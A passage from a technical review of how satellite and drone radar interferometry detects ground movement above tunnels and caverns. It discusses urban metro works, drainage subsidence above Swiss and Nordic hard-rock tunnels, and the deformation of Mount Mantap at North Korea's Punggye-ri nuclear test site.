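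The ground on the north-western side of the cavern was already sinking when the satellite series began in January 2018, more than four months before crews started digging the cavern. Wnuk and colleagues attribute this mainly to the station pit and the two bored tunnels, with pumping as another possible cause. The 25 millimetres therefore results from the whole project, and the cavern's share is unknown. The ground kept sinking after the digging ended, until at least July 2019.

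This excavation was easier to measure than the Amsterdam tunnels because the ground moved slowly. Even at the peak rate of about 25 millimetres a year, it moved less than a millimetre between images taken 12 days apart, so the phase cycles were easy to count. The same may be true of other large halls in soft ground, because crews usually dig them in stages over many months.

In other respects, the Los Angeles cavern is a poor guide to how a secret hall would appear in radar data. The ground above the cavern is thinner than the cavern is wide, and a secret hall would probably be much deeper. The trough formulas suggest that at a depth of 100 metres in the same kind of ground, the cavern would cause about 2 millimetres of settlement instead of 18. In strong rock, the settlement would be even smaller. A remote hillside would also lack downtown's thousands of persistent scatterers, and there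 would be no published ground survey to reveal errors in the radar measurements.

### Newer studies: drones and free images

Drones can survey a site as often as the work requires, without the long wait between satellite passes, which should make it easier to count phase cycles during rapid settlement. In *Tunneling-induced Ground Subsidence Revealed by Spaceborne and UAV-borne Synthetic Aperture Radar Interferometry*, Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) flew a miniature radar on a drone over metro works on Longcheng Avenue in Shenzhen, China. Above a stretch where crews were tunnelling and injecting grout, they measured movement ranging from 27 millimetres in one direction to about 10 in the other, and checked the results against persistent scatterers. But a drone has to fly near the site, and it cannot collect images of a past excavation.

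The free Sentinel-1 archive is more useful to an investigator working years later. *Evaluating Metro Construction Impacts on Urban Ground Stability Using Multi-Temporal Sentinel-1 InSAR* (Coskun, Bayik and colleagues, 2026) used 213 of its images, from January 2019 to October 2025, to study a metro line under construction at Gebze, near Istanbul. The line is 15.4 kilometres long and has 11 stations. The fastest movement, up to about 13.5 millimetres a year, was at the first station, near the coast. One point there moved about 40 millimetres in roughly a year and 20 more over the following four years.

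This pattern looks like a burst of digging followed by slow settling, but Coskun and colleagues had no ground measurements to check it against. Three other stations also showed a sharp drop just before 2021, and crews may have been digging at several stations at once. A disturbance at the radar's reference point or an error in one part of the image series could also produce simultaneous drops at different stations. Only construction records or a ground survey could determine the cause.

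The Busan study gives a better idea of the size of such errors. Kim, Hwang and Park (2026), in *Surface Displacement Monitoring for Urban Underground Transportation Infrastructure Construction*, analysed 165 Sentinel-1 images from May 2015 to January 2021 along the route of an underground road in the South Korean city. The bedrock is mainly hard andesite and granodiorite, with looser deposits in the low-lying districts. The team chose 68 control locations where they expected no movement because of the distance from the tunnel. Readings at most of these locations still varied by up to 10 millimetres either way, and readings in three clusters varied by up to 20.

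Kim and colleagues suggest that excavation may have affected those three clusters, which would mean the tunnel's influence reached further than they had assumed. Otherwise, the noise there was larger than usual. In either case, the subsidence of up to 20 millimetres that they report near a road junction and along a river is no bigger than the movement at some of the supposedly stable points. These results give reason to doubt that Sentinel-1 can reliably detect changes of 2 or 3 millimetres in every city.

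### Lost points and missed days

Measurement points are scarce above these excavations partly because crews dig up the road, park machinery on it and put up hoardings. Scoular tried to fill such gaps by installing corner reflectors, metal targets that return a strong radar echo, at nine places in London. The reflectors were easy to identify in X-band images but less clear in C-band. Outsiders could not install a reflector above a secret project.

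Coherence might be better preserved above a hall inside a mountain, because crews could dig it from a side tunnel and leave the slope directly overhead untouched. Most of the coherence loss would then be around the entrance and the heaps of excavated rock, and bare rock above the hall could stay coherent for years. Forest or winter snow would remove much of that advantage.

If a point drops permanently by 5 millimetres and stays coherent, the drop appears in every later image, however long the interval between images. With a long interval, though, the analyst can't tell exactly when the point dropped or, for larger drops, by how many phase cycles. Movements that reverse are easier to miss altogether. The rise in Soho Square lasted less than a month, so a satellite that returns every 24 days might have recorded it once or not at all. An analyst could reasonably treat a single odd measurement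 as noise.

In all these cities, the researchers also knew where the tunnels were. In Amsterdam they examined a strip about 100 metres wide along the route, and in Busan a 500-metre corridor. Knowing where to look makes a weak signal much more convincing. An analyst searching a city of 400 square kilometres for a trough the size of the one in Los Angeles would have to check about 13,000 separate patches. If the analyst flagged every patch that appeared to sink by more than three standard deviations, noise alone would produce about 18 false alarms, even if the ground were still and the errors were normally distributed.

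The ground in a city can move before a tunnel project begins, and in places away from its works. Macdonald, Iannacone and colleagues studied three tunnel projects and found that settlement began where and when the crews were digging, but they also found unexpected movement away from the works. Scoular examined the route of a London sewer tunnel before construction and found that much of the significant subsidence came from Crossrail's tunnels and pumping. Scoular could identify the source because Crossrail was a public project.

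## Deep tunnels in hard rock and the groundwater they drain

When strong rock closes in around a deep tunnel, the surface barely sinks. For a 12-metre tunnel in good granite, the elastic calculation gave less than a fifth of a millimetre of settlement. A tunnel below the water table can have a far larger effect because it drains the surrounding rock. The resulting loss of water pressure can lower a mountainside by several centimetres over an area kilometres wide. Engineers discovered this by accident, from damage to a dam and a routine road survey.

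### The Zeuzier dam and the Gotthard road tunnel

In the autumn of 1978, surveyors found that the Zeuzier dam, a concrete arch 156 metres high in the Swiss Alps, was bending upstream. Engineers first attributed this to the warm season, but by early 1979 the movement was too large for that explanation, and they ordered the reservoir emptied. At the time, crews were digging an exploratory gallery for a road tunnel about 1.5 kilometres from the dam, and water was pouring into the gallery at hundreds of litres a second, with peaks of 1,000.

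The dam site sank 13 centimetres and the valley sides moved 7.5 centimetres closer together, according to *Gotthard Base Tunnel* (2024), a case history from the international geotechnical society ISSMGE. The dam cracked, and repairs took several years. The sinking began just as the gallery reached the area of the dam. It was fastest at the start and gradually stopped over six to eight years.

The rock at Zeuzier was fractured limestone that held water under pressure. Few engineers expected similar settlement in granite and gneiss, where pores make up 1% of the volume or less. Crews dug a 16.9-kilometre road tunnel under the Gotthard Pass between 1970 and 1977, and in 1998 the Swiss Federal Office of Topography completed a routine levelling survey of the road over the pass. *Consolidation settlements above deep tunnels in fractured crystalline rock* (Zangerl, Evans and colleagues, 2008) compares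 that survey with earlier ones. Between 1918 and 1970 the ground rose by about 1 millimetre a year, as the Alps generally do. After 1970 it sank by up to 12 centimetres along a 10-kilometre stretch of road several hundred metres above the tunnel.

The measurement is reliable. Its standard deviation at the lowest point is 4.8 millimetres, most of the survey marks sit on bedrock or on concrete attached to it, and the sinking area is too large for a landslide. An independent comparison of positions measured in 1920 and 2000 also showed sinking, though with much larger errors, in a trough that reached no more than 2 kilometres to either side of the tunnel.

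The cause is a little less certain, because the surveys do not show when in those 28 years the ground sank. The Swiss Army has also dug extensive works near the pass, and their location and depth are secret. The best evidence that the road tunnel caused the sinking is that the deepest part of the trough lies over the place where the crews met their largest inflow of water, about 300 litres a second.

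If the trough was roughly an elliptical cone 10 kilometres long, 4 kilometres wide and 12 centimetres deep, its volume was about 1.3 million cubic metres. The crews removed only about 0.8 to 1.1 million cubic metres of rock along the same 10 kilometres. Unlike the dip over a collapsed hall, a drainage trough can have a larger volume than the excavation, because the lost volume comes from fractures and pores throughout the mountain.

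### How draining the rock lowers the surface

Below the water table, water fills the fractures in the rock and pushes their walls apart. The water pressure rises by about 1 megapascal for every 100 metres of depth. When a tunnel cuts into a water-bearing fault, the water flows into the tunnel, which is at atmospheric pressure.

The drop in pressure first spreads along the fault. At the Gotthard, the main inflow came from two fault zones, 14 and 19 metres wide. Zangerl and colleagues estimate that the drop could have travelled up such a fault to the surface, 800 metres above, in 8 hours to 165 days. The drop then spreads more slowly through smaller fractures into the rock between the faults, and finally into the pores of the unbroken blocks. The blocks drain within a month if water-carrying fractures are 10 metres apart, but can take about eight years if the fractures are 100 metres apart.

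As the water pressure falls, the fractures close slightly and the blocks of rock between them shrink. Closing a horizontal fracture lowers the ground directly. Most faults at the Gotthard are steep, so closing them mainly moves rock sideways. The blocks between the faults then widen and shorten slightly, which lowers the surface by a smaller amount.

In a companion paper with the same title, Zangerl, Eberhardt and colleagues (2008) modelled both processes. With reasonable values for the rock, closing fractures produced 4 to 5 centimetres of settlement and shrinking blocks another 5 to 6, close to the measured total of 12. The modelled fracture settlement formed a trough about 8.5 kilometres wide, hundreds of times the width of the tunnel. But the two amounts cannot simply be added, and the result depends heavily on the stiffness of the horizontal fractures, which nobody had measured there.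 Changing that stiffness a hundredfold altered the settlement by as much as 12 centimetres. The model shows that drainage can explain the trough, but engineers could not have used it to predict the measured settlement with any confidence.

How much groundwater a tunnel drains depends much less on its size than on the faults it crosses. At the Gotthard, a safety tunnel with a cross-section of only 7 to 10 square metres, dug ahead of the main tunnel, hit the water first. The gallery at Zeuzier was only an exploratory one.

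A tunnel can lower the water pressure deep in the rock, and make the ground sink, without drying up the mountain's springs. In 2000, springs above the central part of the Gotthard road tunnel were still flowing at normal elevations, which suggests that the water table had not dropped much. The water entering the tunnel from the main faults was mostly old and warm and came from below.

### Calculating drainage settlement

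To estimate the settlement s, an engineer divides the rock into layers, works out how much each one shortens, and adds up the results:

s = Σ (Δp / M) × Δz

Here Δp is the fall in water pressure in a layer, Δz is the layer's thickness, and M is its stiffness when it is squeezed vertically and cannot spread sideways.

Suppose a tunnel 100 metres down completely drains rock that was full of water up to the surface. The drop in water pressure is zero at the surface and about 1 megapascal at the tunnel, so it averages about 0.5 megapascals. If the rock's stiffness is 36 gigapascals, about right for unbroken granite, the settlement is 1.4 millimetres (0.5 million pascals × 100 metres / 36 billion pascals). In heavily fractured rock with a stiffness of 5 gigapascals, the settlement is 10 millimetres.

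Settlement caused by drainage increases with tunnel depth, unlike the trough over a tunnel in clay, which becomes shallower. If the rock above the tunnel drains fully, doubling the tunnel's depth doubles both the thickness of the drained column and its average pressure drop, so the settlement is four times as large. In practice the increase is smaller because rock usually becomes stiffer with depth, and rain and snowmelt replace some of the lost water.

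The formula also assumes that the drained zone is much wider than it is deep and that the whole pressure drop compresses the rock. In granite with few cracks, the mineral framework resists part of the compression. Zangerl and colleagues assume that only 45% of the drop compresses the rock, which would reduce the 1.4 millimetres to about 0.6.

For the Gotthard, the same calculation used an average pressure drop of 2.5 megapascals over a thickness of 1,000 metres. With the stiffness of granite samples measured in the laboratory, it gives a settlement of only about 2.5 centimetres. The mountain as a whole has to be nearly five times softer than the samples to settle 12 centimetres. Laboratory cores usually contain no large fractures, so calculations based on them can badly underestimate drainage settlement.

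### Radar over Swiss tunnels

Radar can supply the dates that the Gotthard levelling lacked. The clearest early example comes from a headrace tunnel in the Swiss Alps, which carries water to a power station. It lies more than 2,000 metres above sea level and 200 to 400 metres below the surface. In *Surface subsidence and uplift above a headrace tunnel in metamorphic basement rocks*, Strozzi, Delaloye and colleagues (2011) found that a trough about 4 centimetres deep formed along the tunnel's line between August 1995 and August 1996. A cone-shaped dip of the same depth formed at a second place between 1995 and 1997.

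Crews then lined the tunnel with concrete segments, and between 1997 and 1999 the ground at both places rose by about 1 centimetre. Gauges in nearby deep wells recorded water pressures consistent with both the sinking and the partial recovery. This match is unusually direct evidence for drainage, since a landslide or an error in the radar data would be unlikely to reverse when the water pressure did. Most of the settlement remained, so an analyst could still measure it by comparing images from before the digging with ones from years later.

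The largest test was the Gotthard Base Tunnel, a 57-kilometre railway tunnel up to 2.5 kilometres below the surface. *Widespread Surface Subsidence Induced in Alpine Hard Rocks* (Strozzi, Caduff and colleagues, 2014) reports that Envisat images from 2003 to 2010, during excavation, showed sinking of 2 to 12 millimetres a year in villages and on thinly vegetated slopes above the tunnel. ERS images from 1992 to 2000 showed no movement in the same areas. A fuller account, *Widespread surface subsidence measured with satellite SAR interferometry* (Strozzi, Caduff and colleagues, 2017), gives the range as 1 to 12 millimetres a year and includes places that no other survey covered.

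The earlier images make this much stronger evidence than a map of sinking ground alone. Many slopes in the Alps creep downhill, and plants and damp soil can produce false trends, but these effects would probably have appeared in the 1990s too. ERS and Envisat both used C-band and flew in the same orbit, so they viewed each slope in nearly the same way. The new movement began in the right period and followed the tunnel's route, which a general change in weather would not explain.

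The comparison is more convincing for the fast rates than for the slow ones, because an earlier movement of 12 millimetres a year would have been obvious, while one of 1 or 2 millimetres might have gone unnoticed. With 40 images over eight years and 5 millimetres of noise in each, the error in the rate would ideally be about 0.3 millimetres a year, but real errors in mountains are probably several times larger. The two series also leave a gap between 2000 and 2003.

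Other measurements agree with the radar. At 12 millimetres a year, a point would sink 84 millimetres in seven years, and *Groundwater drainage-induced rock mass deformation during the Gotthard Base Tunnel excavation* (2022) reports surface displacements of up to 10 centimetres during and after construction.

### Protecting the dams above the base tunnel

Three arch dams stand near the route of the base tunnel. To avoid a repeat of Zeuzier, the tunnel's builders began surveying the dams in 2000, about five years before crews passed beneath the area. The surveys showed that valleys above the route widened and narrowed with the seasons, as Hansmann, Loew and Evans describe in *Reversible rock-slope deformations caused by cyclic water-table fluctuations in mountain slopes*. This natural movement occurred as snowmelt and heavy rain changed the height of the water table. In a short series of radar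 images, it could look like the effect of drainage.

The builders also limited how much water the tunnel could drain from the rock. Near the Nalps dam, the limit was 456,000 cubic metres for each 500 metres of tunnel dug in 12 months, an average of about 14 litres a second. When the crews met an inflow of 13 litres a second there, they grouted the fractures, injecting material to seal them. It took 100 working days to reduce the flow to 3 litres a second.

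ISSMGE puts the long-term settlement at 62 millimetres at Nalps and 12 millimetres at the Santa Maria dam, about 2.5 kilometres to the side of the tunnel. These figures come from a model that engineers corrected with measurements in 2015. They found no significant harmful effect at the Curnera dam, which is farther away.

Drainage also changes when the ground moves. At Whitechapel, the direct settlement occurred within about 35 metres of the tunnel face. Near Nalps, surveyors detected settlement when the face was still 500 to 1,000 metres away, and it was fastest only after the face had advanced about a kilometre past. Such movement is slow enough for a satellite that returns every few weeks to track it without ambiguity in the number of phase cycles.

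### Vaðlaheiði and Sørfjorden

Radar studies have also linked leaking tunnels to sinking ground outside the Alps, but the evidence is weaker. The Vaðlaheiði road tunnel in northern Iceland is 7.4 kilometres long and up to about 500 metres deep. Digging began in July 2013, and in February 2014, after 1.9 kilometres, crews struck a water vein that released about 350 litres a second. The tunnel was still discharging about 250 litres a second in January 2021, some of it geothermal water.

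*Potential link between mountain subsidence and water discharge from a tunnel* uses Sentinel-1 images from four tracks. Part of the hill sank by about 10 millimetres between the summers of 2015 and 2016, then by about 5 millimetres a year until the summer of 2020, or roughly 30 millimetres in all. Envisat images from 2004 to 2010 show no sinking there, which provides a quiet period for comparison, as at the Gotthard. However, no images cover the five years in between. The first Sentinel-1 images were taken more than a year after water broke into the tunnel, so they missed the start of any settlement, which may have been its fastest part.

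At Sørfjorden in northern Norway, crews built about 10 kilometres of tunnels for a hydropower plant between June 2015 and September 2020. Inflows of more than 16 litres a second helped delay the work by a year and a half, and the crews used 19 times as much grouting cement as planned. In *Leakage During Hydropower Tunnel Construction*, Marck, Ottemöller and colleagues (2026) found that the ground above sank by up to 5 millimetres a year between 2015 and 2019. The sinking area followed the tunnel and extended several hundred metres on either side.

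This movement was probably real, because it appeared in both ascending and descending images and the ground on each side moved inward, towards the tunnel, as it should around a settlement trough. The movement stopped after 2019, and the grouting had ended the heavy leakage by the summer of 2020.

A swarm of small earthquakes, the largest of magnitude 2.1, began about 3 kilometres from the tunnel in June 2023 and lasted until mid-2024. Marck and colleagues propose that the leakage may have helped trigger the swarm. A pressure change takes roughly x² / D to spread a distance x through a fault, where D measures how easily pressure spreads. For 3 kilometres and the values of D that they consider plausible, this is between 1 and 4 years, and the swarm began nearly three years after the tunnel was finished.

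That match depends on the start date chosen. Heavy leakage began in the spring of 2016, seven years before the swarm. Earthquake swarms are also common in this part of Norway. In the simplest model, the fall in water pressure should make faults less likely to slip, so Marck and colleagues suggest that the pressure difference broke a natural barrier and let deeper fluids move, which they say needs further modelling. The link between the leakage and the sinking ground is much better supported than the link to the earthquakes.

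### Romeriksporten and the clay of Oslo

In Oslo, soft marine clay lies on top of the bedrock and can make settlement from drainage much worse. Water leaks from the clay into the fractured rock below and from there into the tunnels, which are typically only 20 to 50 metres deep. Most of the shrinkage happens in the clay. The city's first subway tunnel, dug between 1912 and 1916, made apartment and office buildings sink by up to 40 centimetres, as Grøv (2020) notes in *Rock Mass Grouting*.

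According to the settlement formula, if the water pressure in 10 metres of soft clay with a stiffness of 5 megapascals falls by 0.05 megapascals, equivalent to 5 metres of water, the surface sinks by 10 centimetres. The formula gives only 1 centimetre for 100 metres of heavily fractured rock, even with a pressure drop ten times as large.

The Romeriksporten railway tunnel drained groundwater under parts of eastern Oslo in the 1990s. Surveyors had tracked the heights of many houses above it by levelling, so the Geological Survey of Norway could use those houses to test the persistent scatterer method. *Permanent Scatterer InSAR processing* (Dehls, 2006) describes the test, which used 48 ERS images from 1992 to 2002. The radar detected houses that had sunk by up to 2 centimetres, and its measurements agreed closely with the levelling. The tunnel reached the district of Godlia before Hellerud,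 and sinking began in the same order.

Radar also showed that one house had been sinking before surveyors took their first levelling measurement there. In the district of Ellingsrud, levelling from 1997 onwards showed houses sinking steadily. Radar showed that they had been sinking at almost the same rate since 1992, so the tunnel was not the cause.

But the method missed the houses that sank fastest. The Geological Survey of Norway's *Analysis of InSAR data over Romeriksporten* (2004) attributes this to unwrapping errors. Soft clay can sink too far between two ERS images for the software to count the phase cycles correctly. The worst-damaged area can therefore appear on a map as a gap surrounded by moderate sinking.

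### Why the settlement differs so much

More water does not always mean more settlement:

| Tunnel | Water inflow | Sinking at the surface |
|---|---|---|
| Gotthard road tunnel | About 300 litres a second at first, later 8 | Up to 120 mm by 1998 |
| Gotthard Base Tunnel, near Nalps | 13 litres a second, cut to 3 by grouting | About 62 mm in the long term |
| Vaðlaheiði | About 350 litres a second at first, still 250 in 2021 | About 30 mm from 2015 to 2020 |
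| Sørfjorden | More than 16 litres a second until grouted | Up to 5 mm a year from 2015 to 2019 |

Settlement depends on how far the groundwater pressure falls, and inflow is only a rough guide to that. At Vaðlaheiði the flow has hardly weakened, which suggests that rain, snowmelt or deep hot water is replacing much of the drained water and keeping the pressure up. In the road tunnel, the flow from the main faults fell by more than 97%, which is consistent with the tunnel having relieved most of the pressure in the rock that feeds them. *Analysis of water ingress, grouting effort, and pore pressure reduction* (2022), which covers 44 tunnels around Oslo, recommends that builders monitor water pressure in the ground instead of relying on inflow.

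The number and softness of the fractures also matter, and both can change over a short distance. An older railway tunnel a few kilometres east of the Gotthard road tunnel crosses the same fault structures, but its builders met little water in them, perhaps because the rock there is a more layered gneiss. An outside analyst who knew only that a state was digging in gneiss could not say which of these two tunnels the new tunnel would resemble.

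Builders can partly control leakage by grouting. Crews often inject cement through holes drilled ahead of the face to seal fractures before blasting. Ashcroft, Woldmo and colleagues report in *Oslo Fornebu Line metro project* that grouting on a recent metro project in Oslo met strict leakage limits and made a waterproof lining unnecessary in parts of the tunnel, but took up a significant share of the project's cost and time. The builders of a hall full of electronics would want to keep it dry, but they could do so by pumping out the water that leaks in, which would let the rock keep draining.

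### Looking for tunnels that left no trace

All these tunnels attracted attention because they leaked or the ground sank, so a typical tunnel probably has smaller effects. Published radar studies of dry or well-sealed excavations in hard rock, where the ground stayed still, are much harder to find.

The closest is a survey of natural movement at Forsmark in Sweden, where the country's nuclear waste company was investigating a site for a repository. Dehls used 40 ERS images and found nearly 20,000 steady points over 1,500 square kilometres. Natural fracture zones divide the area into three blocks, whose median velocities differed by no more than 0.2 millimetres a year. On ground this stable, a wide bowl sinking at 5 millimetres a year should stand out. But the survey was not designed to look for the effects of an excavation, so it does not show how often one would cause such a bowl.

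Bare, stable-looking rock can also sink for reasons other than drainage. When a Norwegian power company added about 3 cubic kilometres of water to the Svartisen reservoir, the weight pushed the gneiss down by about 4 centimetres, as much as drainage lowered the ground above the Swiss headrace tunnel.

A nuclear waste repository is being built in hard bedrock at Olkiluoto in Finland, and inspectors need to know whether anyone is digging undeclared rooms there. In *Monitoring at the Olkiluoto Repository Site Supports for Safeguards Findings*, Okko and Pentti (2018) assessed which of the site's many measurements could help. They identified microseismic monitoring, which locates the small tremors from blasting and cracking rock, as the only method then in use that gave suitable results. This suggests that they did not expect surface movement to reveal an extra room, even at a closely monitored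 site, although the study was not a test of radar.

Norway could provide a better test because its hydropower plants use more than 4,000 kilometres of water tunnels and its national ground motion service publishes radar measurements for the whole country. Comparing the tunnel routes with these measurements would show what fraction of hard-rock tunnels cause measurable sinking. But most of the plants were built before 1990, so only the newer tunnels would have radar images from before and after the digging.

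## The Punggye-ri nuclear test site

Punggye-ri, in the mountains of north-eastern North Korea, is a rare case where researchers have studied radar images of a site where a secretive state dug tunnels in hard rock. North Korea tested six nuclear devices there between 2006 and 2017, and the largest explosion moved the mountain above it by several metres. Some of the images cover slopes where crews were only digging.

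### Six tests in a granite mountain

The site's highest peak, Mount Mantap, rises to 2,205 metres. *Surface Disturbances at the Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site* (2016), published by the North Korea analysis website 38 North, describes the mountain's core as granite or diorite, both hard rocks. Above the core lie about 200 metres of softer volcanic ash and pumice, topped by a thin layer of basalt. The test tunnels run almost level into the steep mountainside, so the depth of rock above them increases quickly. 38 North estimates that the 2009 test had about 490 metres of rock above it and the September 2016 test about 800.

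The first test, in October 2006, took place about 2 kilometres east of the other five, which followed in May 2009, February 2013, January 2016, September 2016 and September 2017. Gaebler, Ceranna and colleagues (2019), in *A multi-technology analysis of the 2017 North Korean nuclear test*, place those five within a circle 400 metres in radius.

Radar satellites were in orbit during all six tests, but the useful measurements are of those in January 2016 and September 2017. By 2016, Sentinel-1A and ALOS-2, a Japanese L-band satellite, were both taking images of the site. There is little evidence of how the September 2016 test deformed the ground. *INSAR observations of the DPRK event series* (2017), a conference abstract from Lawrence Livermore, mentions lost coherence and signs of subsidence after the 2016 and 2017 tests but gives no amounts. In optical images, 38 North found small landslides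 and patches of disturbed rock after the September 2016 test, but a typhoon had flooded the region days earlier, so the rain may have caused some of the landslides.

### January 2016: uplift or landslide

*Location and source characteristics of the 2016 January 6 North Korean nuclear test* (Wei, 2017) reports possible ground movement in ALOS-2 data and offers two explanations. The shaking may have set off a landslide on Mount Mantap's western slope, moving about 1 square kilometre of ground by up to 10 centimetres, or the explosion may have pushed the surface up.

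The second explanation makes it possible to calculate where the explosion happened. Wei used a standard model, developed for volcanoes, that treats the explosion as a small sphere expanding in uniform elastic rock. He corrected the model for the shape of the mountain. The best fit was a cavity 23 to 27 metres in radius at a depth of 420 to 700 metres, with a horizontal uncertainty of 100 metres. That implies a yield of 11.6 to 24.4 kilotons, which agrees with seismic estimates.

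On flat ground, the model gives the greatest uplift s as:

s = (1 − ν) × V / (πz²)

Here V is the volume by which the cavity pushes the rock outward, z is its depth and ν is Poisson's ratio. A cavity 25 metres in radius has a volume of about 65,000 cubic metres. At a depth of 550 metres, with a Poisson's ratio of 0.25, it would raise the surface by about 5 centimetres.

A single viewing direction makes it hard to tell this uplift from a landslide. A satellite to the west, looking down at 43 degrees from the vertical, would measure five centimetres of uplift as 3.7 centimetres of movement towards it. It would measure ten centimetres of sliding down a westward slope of 27 degrees as 2.8 centimetres towards it, because the westward movement outweighs the drop. From the east at the same angle, the uplift would still measure 3.7 centimetres towards the satellite, but the landslide would measure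 9.4 centimetres away from it. Wei blames the ambiguity mainly on the small number of images available.

Seismometers can locate the tests relative to one another to within 100 metres, but the tests' absolute positions are much less certain. The nearest station that Gaebler and colleagues used is 372 kilometres away, and the official seismic bulletin could only place the 2017 test within an ellipse of 110 square kilometres. Gaebler and colleagues therefore assumed that the January 2016 test happened directly below the largest ground movement measured by radar, and worked out the other locations from there. *Absolute locations of the North Korean nuclear tests* also combines radar data from that test with seismic timing. If the movement was a landslide, locations based on its centre could be wrong for all six tests.

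Researchers also disagree about the Sentinel-1 data. Wei found them decorrelated, while Gaebler and colleagues describe Sentinel results for the 2016 tests as excellent. *North Korea's Nuclear Bomb Test Mapped by Europe's Sentinel-1a*, from GIS Resources, includes a map for the January test that shows areas of both subsidence and uplift. The teams may have used different image pairs or processing. Fresh snow on a wooded mountain could decorrelate one C-band pair but not another.

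### September 2017: too much movement for phase

The sixth test, on 3 September 2017, was far larger. The US Geological Survey measured its magnitude as 6.3, compared with 5.1 for the January 2016 test. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *The rise, collapse, and compaction of Mt. Mantap*, found that ALOS-2 radar images lost coherence over about 9 square kilometres around the summit.

Phase failed there partly because the explosion shook loose rock and vegetation from the slopes, and partly because the movement varied too steeply. If the displacement along the line of sight changes by 3 metres over 500 metres, neighbouring 20-metre pixels differ by 12 centimetres, well beyond the unwrapping limits of both C-band and L-band. L-band could still measure the gentler movement further from the summit. Gaebler and colleagues used ALOS-2 phase to map movements of up to 10 centimetres in either direction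 over about 3 by 4 kilometres, but found Sentinel-1 and TerraSAR-X phase unusable in the central part.

Suárez and Berrocal (2019), in *The Potential use of Interferometric Techniques*, report 0.4 metres of subsidence from a Sentinel-1 interferogram of the same test. This is weak evidence, because measuring a drop of that size would require the software to count about 14 cycles correctly across badly disturbed ground. Their conference poster also calls the collapsed flank eastern in some places and western in others.

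Wang and colleagues instead used offset tracking, which compares the brightness of two images and doesn't need phase. The software takes a small patch of the first image and slides it across the second until the patterns of bright and dark pixels match best. If the best match is two pixels from the original position, the ground in that patch has moved two pixels. By fitting a smooth curve around the best match, the software can measure shifts of a fraction of a pixel.

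For each pair of images, offset tracking measures how each patch moved along the line of sight and along the satellite's flight path, which runs roughly north-south. It can therefore measure the northward movement that phase mostly misses. Ascending and descending passes together give four measurements, enough to calculate the movement east, north and up.

This method is less precise than interferometry, with an error of about a tenth of the image resolution. Wang and colleagues used the highest-resolution TerraSAR-X images, which resolve 0.45 metres along the line of sight and 1.1 metres along the flight path, so their errors were roughly 4.5 and 11 centimetres. Those errors are small compared with a movement of several metres, but they would hide the settlement over almost any tunnel.

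### Explosion, collapse and compaction

Wang and colleagues used four satellite tracks to map the movement on a 300-metre grid. The mountain's flanks moved outward by up to 3.5 metres, and the centre sank by about 0.5 metres. The images covered the explosion and roughly the week after it.

This pattern is hard to explain by an explosion alone. On flat ground, an expanding sphere that pushes the surface 3.5 metres sideways would lift the ground directly above it by about 9 metres. A steep mountain responds differently, so Wang and colleagues calculated the movement using Mount Mantap's actual shape. They modelled the explosion, the immediate collapse of its cavity and the damaged rock around it as a sphere 300 metres in radius. The model reproduced the sideways movement but still produced too little sinking.

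To fix this, they added a much larger zone of shrinking rock, about 1,600 metres across and 940 metres high. They propose that rock broken by the explosion settled into a smaller volume, as broken rock did over months and years at the Nevada Test Site. They had no independent evidence for the zone's shape, so they assumed an ellipsoid and adjusted its size to fit the radar data.

Seismic records helped to establish the order of these processes. A second, smaller event occurred 8 minutes and 32 seconds after the explosion. Wang and colleagues found that its seismic waves, turned upside down and multiplied by 60, closely matched those from the explosion, which suggests that rock near the explosion moved inward. They located the second event about 700 metres south of the explosion, under a flank that had sunk, and interpret it as the collapse of the rubble column above the explosion, nearby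 tunnels, or both.

The slow compaction produced no recognisable seismic signal of its own. The evidence for it is the size of the movement measured by radar, which corresponds to a magnitude of 5.5, or about two and a half times the seismic moment of the magnitude 5.24 explosion. But radar recorded only the total movement between images, so it can't show whether the compaction took minutes or days. The calculated magnitude also depends on the stiffness of the rock, which Wang and colleagues assumed to be 5.7 gigapascals based on other measurements.

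A landslide could also have moved the flanks outward. Wang and colleagues largely rule this out because the ground moved nearly horizontally instead of parallel to the slope. Baek, Jung and Kim (2020), in *Satellite radar observation of large surface collapses*, give landslides a larger role, partly because 84% of their horizontal measurements pointed within 90 degrees of the downhill direction. An explosion under a peak would produce a similar percentage, since outward is downhill on every side, so this figure can't show how much of the movement was sliding. Some of it probably was, because optical images show landslides.

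### Depth and yield

Several teams estimated the depth and yield of the 2017 test, and their results differ by more than some of the stated errors:

| Study | Main evidence | Depth below the summit | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | TerraSAR-X offset tracking and seismic waves | 450 ± 100 m | 171–209 kilotons |
| Sreejith and colleagues | ALOS-2 phase | 542 ± 30 m | 245–271 kilotons |
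| Gaebler and colleagues | Seismic waves | 400–800 m | 160–400 kilotons |

Sreejith, Agrawal and Rajawat (2020), in *Constraints on the location, depth and yield*, used phase from the mountain's flanks, where the ground moved by up to 0.5 metres along the line of sight, and excluded the summit, where the phase had decorrelated. The Royal Astronomical Society's *Space-based radar suggests North Korean nuke equivalent to '17 Hiroshimas'* reports their estimate of 66 metres for the cavity's radius and places the explosion about 2.5 kilometres north of the tunnel entrance.

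The 30-metre depth error is probably too small. Wang and colleagues warn that uneven rock and small surface movements can bias this kind of model. They also doubt their best fit to the seismic and radar data, because rock breaking loose near the surface makes the source look shallower than it is. A tunnel rising gently from the entrance would be about 600 to 700 metres below the summit, so the best fit is probably about 150 metres or more too shallow.

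The depth affects the yield estimate, which Wang and colleagues calculated from the seismic waves, the assumed properties of the rock and the depth from the radar model. Their best estimate was 191 kilotons. The range in the table covers depths of 350 to 550 metres, which excludes the depth implied by the tunnel. The abstract of their accepted manuscript gives a much wider range, 120 to 304 kilotons, which overlaps with the other two estimates and better reflects how uncertain the yield is.

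Baek and colleagues argue that the yield of 191 kilotons is probably too low, because the collapse cancelled some of the uplift from the explosion. This criticism only partly applies, because Wang and colleagues included collapse and compaction in their model, used the surface movement to find the depth, and took the energy from seismic data.

The radar and seismic locations also disagree slightly. Wang and colleagues give a horizontal error of 50 metres for their location, but Gaebler and colleagues place the explosion more than 400 metres west of it. Gaebler's location depends on the January 2016 radar signal, so a landslide on the western slope could have shifted it west. Sreejith and colleagues give a longitude within 100 metres of Wang's. The latitude in their abstract is about 30 kilometres south of Mount Mantap and is presumably a misprint.

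### Did the tunnels collapse?

Baek and colleagues looked for smaller areas of collapse within the larger area that moved. In offset tracking, larger matching patches give more precise results but blur small features, so they measured the ALOS-2 images with 36 patch sizes and took the median result in each neighbourhood. On ground that should have been stable, the errors were about 3 to 4 centimetres.

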